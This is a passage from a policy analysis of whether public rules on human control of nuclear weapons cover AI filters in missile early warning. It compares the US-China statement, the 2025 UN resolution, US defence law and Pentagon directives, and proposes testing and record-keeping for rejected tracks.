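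Saltini wants a moratorium on neural networks in critical parts of nuclear command until people can explain the networks' results. In her fictional scenario, a model has never missed a test launch, so an operator believes its false report of a submarine attack, and a nuclear war follows. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that machine learning could offset human error, but warns that its limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". This warning is a stronger objection to a hidden filter than to an advisory system whose reasons officers can read.

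Hruby and Miller give the most useful answer because they separate the uses of AI. They judge that using AI with today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if governments manage the risks, although in 2021 they found neither sufficiently transparent systems nor adequate methods for testing them. They are more worried about AI combined with new sensors that could both track missiles in flight and find mobile launchers on the ground. A country that feared losing its launchers might adopt a policy of firing on warning. One country could then become better at rejecting false alarms while another became more likely to act on them.

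Most of these claims rest on argument. Hruby and Miller say they hypothesised most of the applications they discuss from their knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Experiments support some parts of the claims, including automation bias, distrust of algorithms and the ease with which altered inputs can fool neural networks. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on nuclear automation with British members of parliament and the public, but they tested responses to threats of automated launch rather than to advice about a warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-assisted search that found several hundred works published since 2022, most of them negative in mood, but this opinion is not evidence of how warning crews would perform.

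The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to settle the question. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), an update to their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Researchers could use the time to test an adviser in exercises, with some crews receiving its advice and others not. If the adviser disputed 5 per cent of real attacks, they would need about 450 simulated attacks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. They could also put the same fault into the warning system and the adviser's sources to see how often it caused both the system and the adviser to err.

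## Rules on human control of nuclear weapons and the dismissal of alarms

Sankaran's AI adviser would leave every decision to people, so it would comply with the public rules on AI and nuclear weapons. A filter that deletes a missile track before any officer sees it would probably comply with most of these rules too. Governments wrote them mainly to stop a machine from ordering a nuclear strike, and they barely cover machines that control which warnings people receive.

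### The US-China statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

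A machine that ordered a launch would break this commitment, but on the plain meaning of the words, one that dismissed a warning would not, because it would not be deciding to use nuclear weapons. A lawyer could argue more broadly that leaders who never hear of an attack have lost control over whether to respond. The readout does not define human control, so both readings are possible, but the narrow one is more natural.

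The two leaders also called for developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". The phrase covers warning software but is too general to show whether a particular filter complies. A government could merge satellite and radar data into a single score without breaking the commitment to human control, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

### The UN resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is wider, demanding human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", whether or not they use AI. Specialists usually count warning sensors as part of these systems, but the resolution does not define the term or mention early warning.

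Another paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A filter that dismisses a track does not initiate such a decision, so only the general requirements for control and oversight could apply to it. A government might say that it meets these requirements because engineers set the filter's threshold and can switch the filter off.

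The preamble expresses concern about misleading AI outputs, but the harm it names is the accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This is the danger of a false alarm, and the preamble doesn't mention the danger that software might hide a real attack.

The wording that best covers warning software is in a British and French commitment that the resolution quotes. The two countries promise human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Launch warnings inform such decisions, so it would be hard to argue that the commitment doesn't cover deleting the only track of a real missile. Either government could still argue that removing ordinary clutter is routine and not "critical", although nobody can know at the time which rejected track was the important one.

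Mexico proposed the resolution, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The reasons for the votes against the nuclear resolution are not entirely clear. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes a US objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", but that objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The magazine considers the US vote against the nuclear text consistent with the same outlook.

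France's position is harder to explain. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France among the eight states that opposed the nuclear text in committee, even though the text cites France's own commitment. The United Nations account of the vote on the companion resolution does not list France among the five states that opposed it or the five that abstained. France therefore probably objected to something specific to the nuclear text, not to UN work on military AI as such.

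The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry between states and the divide between those with and without nuclear weapons limit what this process can achieve.

### US law and policy

Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's main sentence, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

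All three concern weapons or orders sent down the chain of command, whereas a warning travels up it. Dual phenomenology is arguably a nuclear safeguard, so a model that erased the difference between satellite and radar evidence might conflict with the policy. But Congress wrote "should not" and included no test for deciding whether it does.

The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it as permitting AI in early warning. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says that people must keep control of decisions such as whether to use nuclear weapons. On this reading, Congress allowed learned filters without setting a specific standard for them.

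A Senate committee has since proposed a firmer rule in its bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would again not cover dismissing a warning, because it applies only to decisions to "initiate" a launch or detonation. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

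Neither version was law by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had not taken up its own after a procedural vote failed. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not enact one before 3 January 2027.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. The directive would cover a learned classifier in Patriot, because Patriot is a weapon system, but it might not cover the same classifier in a satellite ground station, because the station doesn't fire weapons.

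CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change might cover a tool that combines tracking data and assigns interceptors to missiles. It would be less likely to cover a filter that only discards tracks, even though the filter determines which targets the other software can choose from.

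The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version.

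Trump's memorandum covers a learned warning filter, although its public text has no clause on nuclear weapons. It requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which for a warning filter would include a mass attack unlike anything in its training data. Controllability means people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. A filter that deleted tracks without keeping a record would have trouble meeting that definition.

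The memorandum also cancelled a 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. Under that guidance, agencies had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a President's nuclear decisions. This wording came much closer to covering warning software than section 1638 does. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of US nuclear policy, contained a similar commitment. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain an equivalent rule, so the cancellation doesn't show that practice has changed.

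### Testing, records and confirmation

The table compares what the public texts require. It covers only the policy sentence of section 1638 and relies on Liang's description of the Senate bill.

| Text | Testing | Training-data records | Independent confirmation | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
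| UN resolution, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| Section 1638 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Action to carry out a President's decision |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | Records of target-selection data and logic; none reported for training data | None reported | Supervision, intervention and manual control |
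| White House memorandum, 2026 | Required for all AI, with standard methods to follow | Nothing | Nothing | Ability to monitor and correct |

The column on independent confirmation shows that a rule's absence from these texts is weak evidence of its absence in practice. None of the texts is known to require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, yet the United States has required this for decades. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed also sets out detailed duties for warning crews that no public AI rule mentions. Similar instructions may exist for learned filters.

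The Senate bill has the most detail on testing. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that covered systems work in realistic conditions, though Liang notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it covered warning software, developers could record every launch that a filter wrongly rejected and another source later revealed. NORAD had no such record of its computer faults before June 1980.

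The bill's fail-safe requirement, which calls for mechanisms that let people take manual control, would be harder to apply to a filter. Manual control can stop a weapon from firing, but for a warning filter it means showing the crew every track. This would help in a mass attack. On an ordinary day, however, it would bring back all the false tracks the filter was built to remove.

Other parts of the Pentagon are developing rules on training data. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, their versions and the significant datasets involved. People must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

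These records could show that one coding model had written two supposedly independent warning programs. But the instruction deals with AI as a programming tool, so developers probably would not have to record the missile tracks used to train a filter. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for training-data documentation in its 2026 request, which shows that the Pentagon can require it by contract without a general rule.

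### Should the rules cover early warning?

The main argument for extending the rules to the dismissal of alarms is that people cannot control a decision they don't know they have to make. A President could keep sole authority to launch while a model determined whether he heard of an attack. That arrangement would count as full human control under a rule that covers only the order to launch.

The case for international rules is stronger for false alarms than for wrongly dismissed attacks. If one country's software reports an attack that isn't happening, another country may suffer the retaliation, so foreign governments have an interest in how the software works. If a filter dismisses a real attack, most of the harm falls on the country that installed it. That country already has a strong reason to be careful, though its officials may not know how often the filter is wrong. Domestic testing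 rules would address that problem more directly than a treaty.

A rule would also have to allow for existing automation. The SBIRS satellites image the Earth 8,640 times a day, and no crew could review everything that clutter suppression removes from those images. Requiring a person to approve every machine dismissal would therefore outlaw systems that have run for decades.

The rule could instead apply once the software has formed a track. At the published rate, the software forms about 217 tracks a day, which people can handle. The rule could require the system to keep every rejected track where an officer can find it. But developers might then move the learned model to an earlier stage, where it could reject detections before they became a track. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require a test of the whole chain, from the sensor's data to the crew's screen, to measure how many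 launches are lost.

The rule should also apply to hand-written filters. A fixed brightness threshold can hide a faint missile as completely as a neural network can, and a rule limited to AI would give developers a reason to use other methods to avoid the tests.

A badly written rule could block a safer tool. In the earlier example, a crew overlooked 2 per cent of launches without a filter and 1 per cent with one. If the filter wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent, the crew and filter together would miss about 15 launches in 1,000, compared with 20 without the filter. Banning the filter would therefore mean about five more missed launches in every 1,000. Requiring the same crew to review every rejection immediately might have the same effect, because they would have to check all the false tracks again. A separate team could audit the rejected tracks without adding to the crew's work. These figures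 are invented, and a filter with a high enough miss rate would reverse the result, which is a good reason for the rule to limit total misses and require evidence that the filter meets that limit.

The most serious objection to an international agreement is that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a warning filter is a file on a classified computer, and its owners could replace it minutes after an inspection. Letting a rival examine the filter would also help that rival design an attack that the filter would dismiss as a false alarm. No government is likely to accept that risk, so a promise about warning software would rest mostly on trust.

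The same is true of the 2024 statement, since neither country can inspect how the other would decide to launch. The United States and China could add the word "informing", which Britain and France use, to their commitment without revealing anything about their satellites or software. This would be no easier to verify, but it would give officials in each country a public standard to cite when a developer proposed a filter that deletes tracks before anyone sees them. The UN resolution already invites nuclear-weapon states to report such policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In such a report, a state could publish its rule on retaining rejected tracks and keep the filter's thresholds and test results secret.
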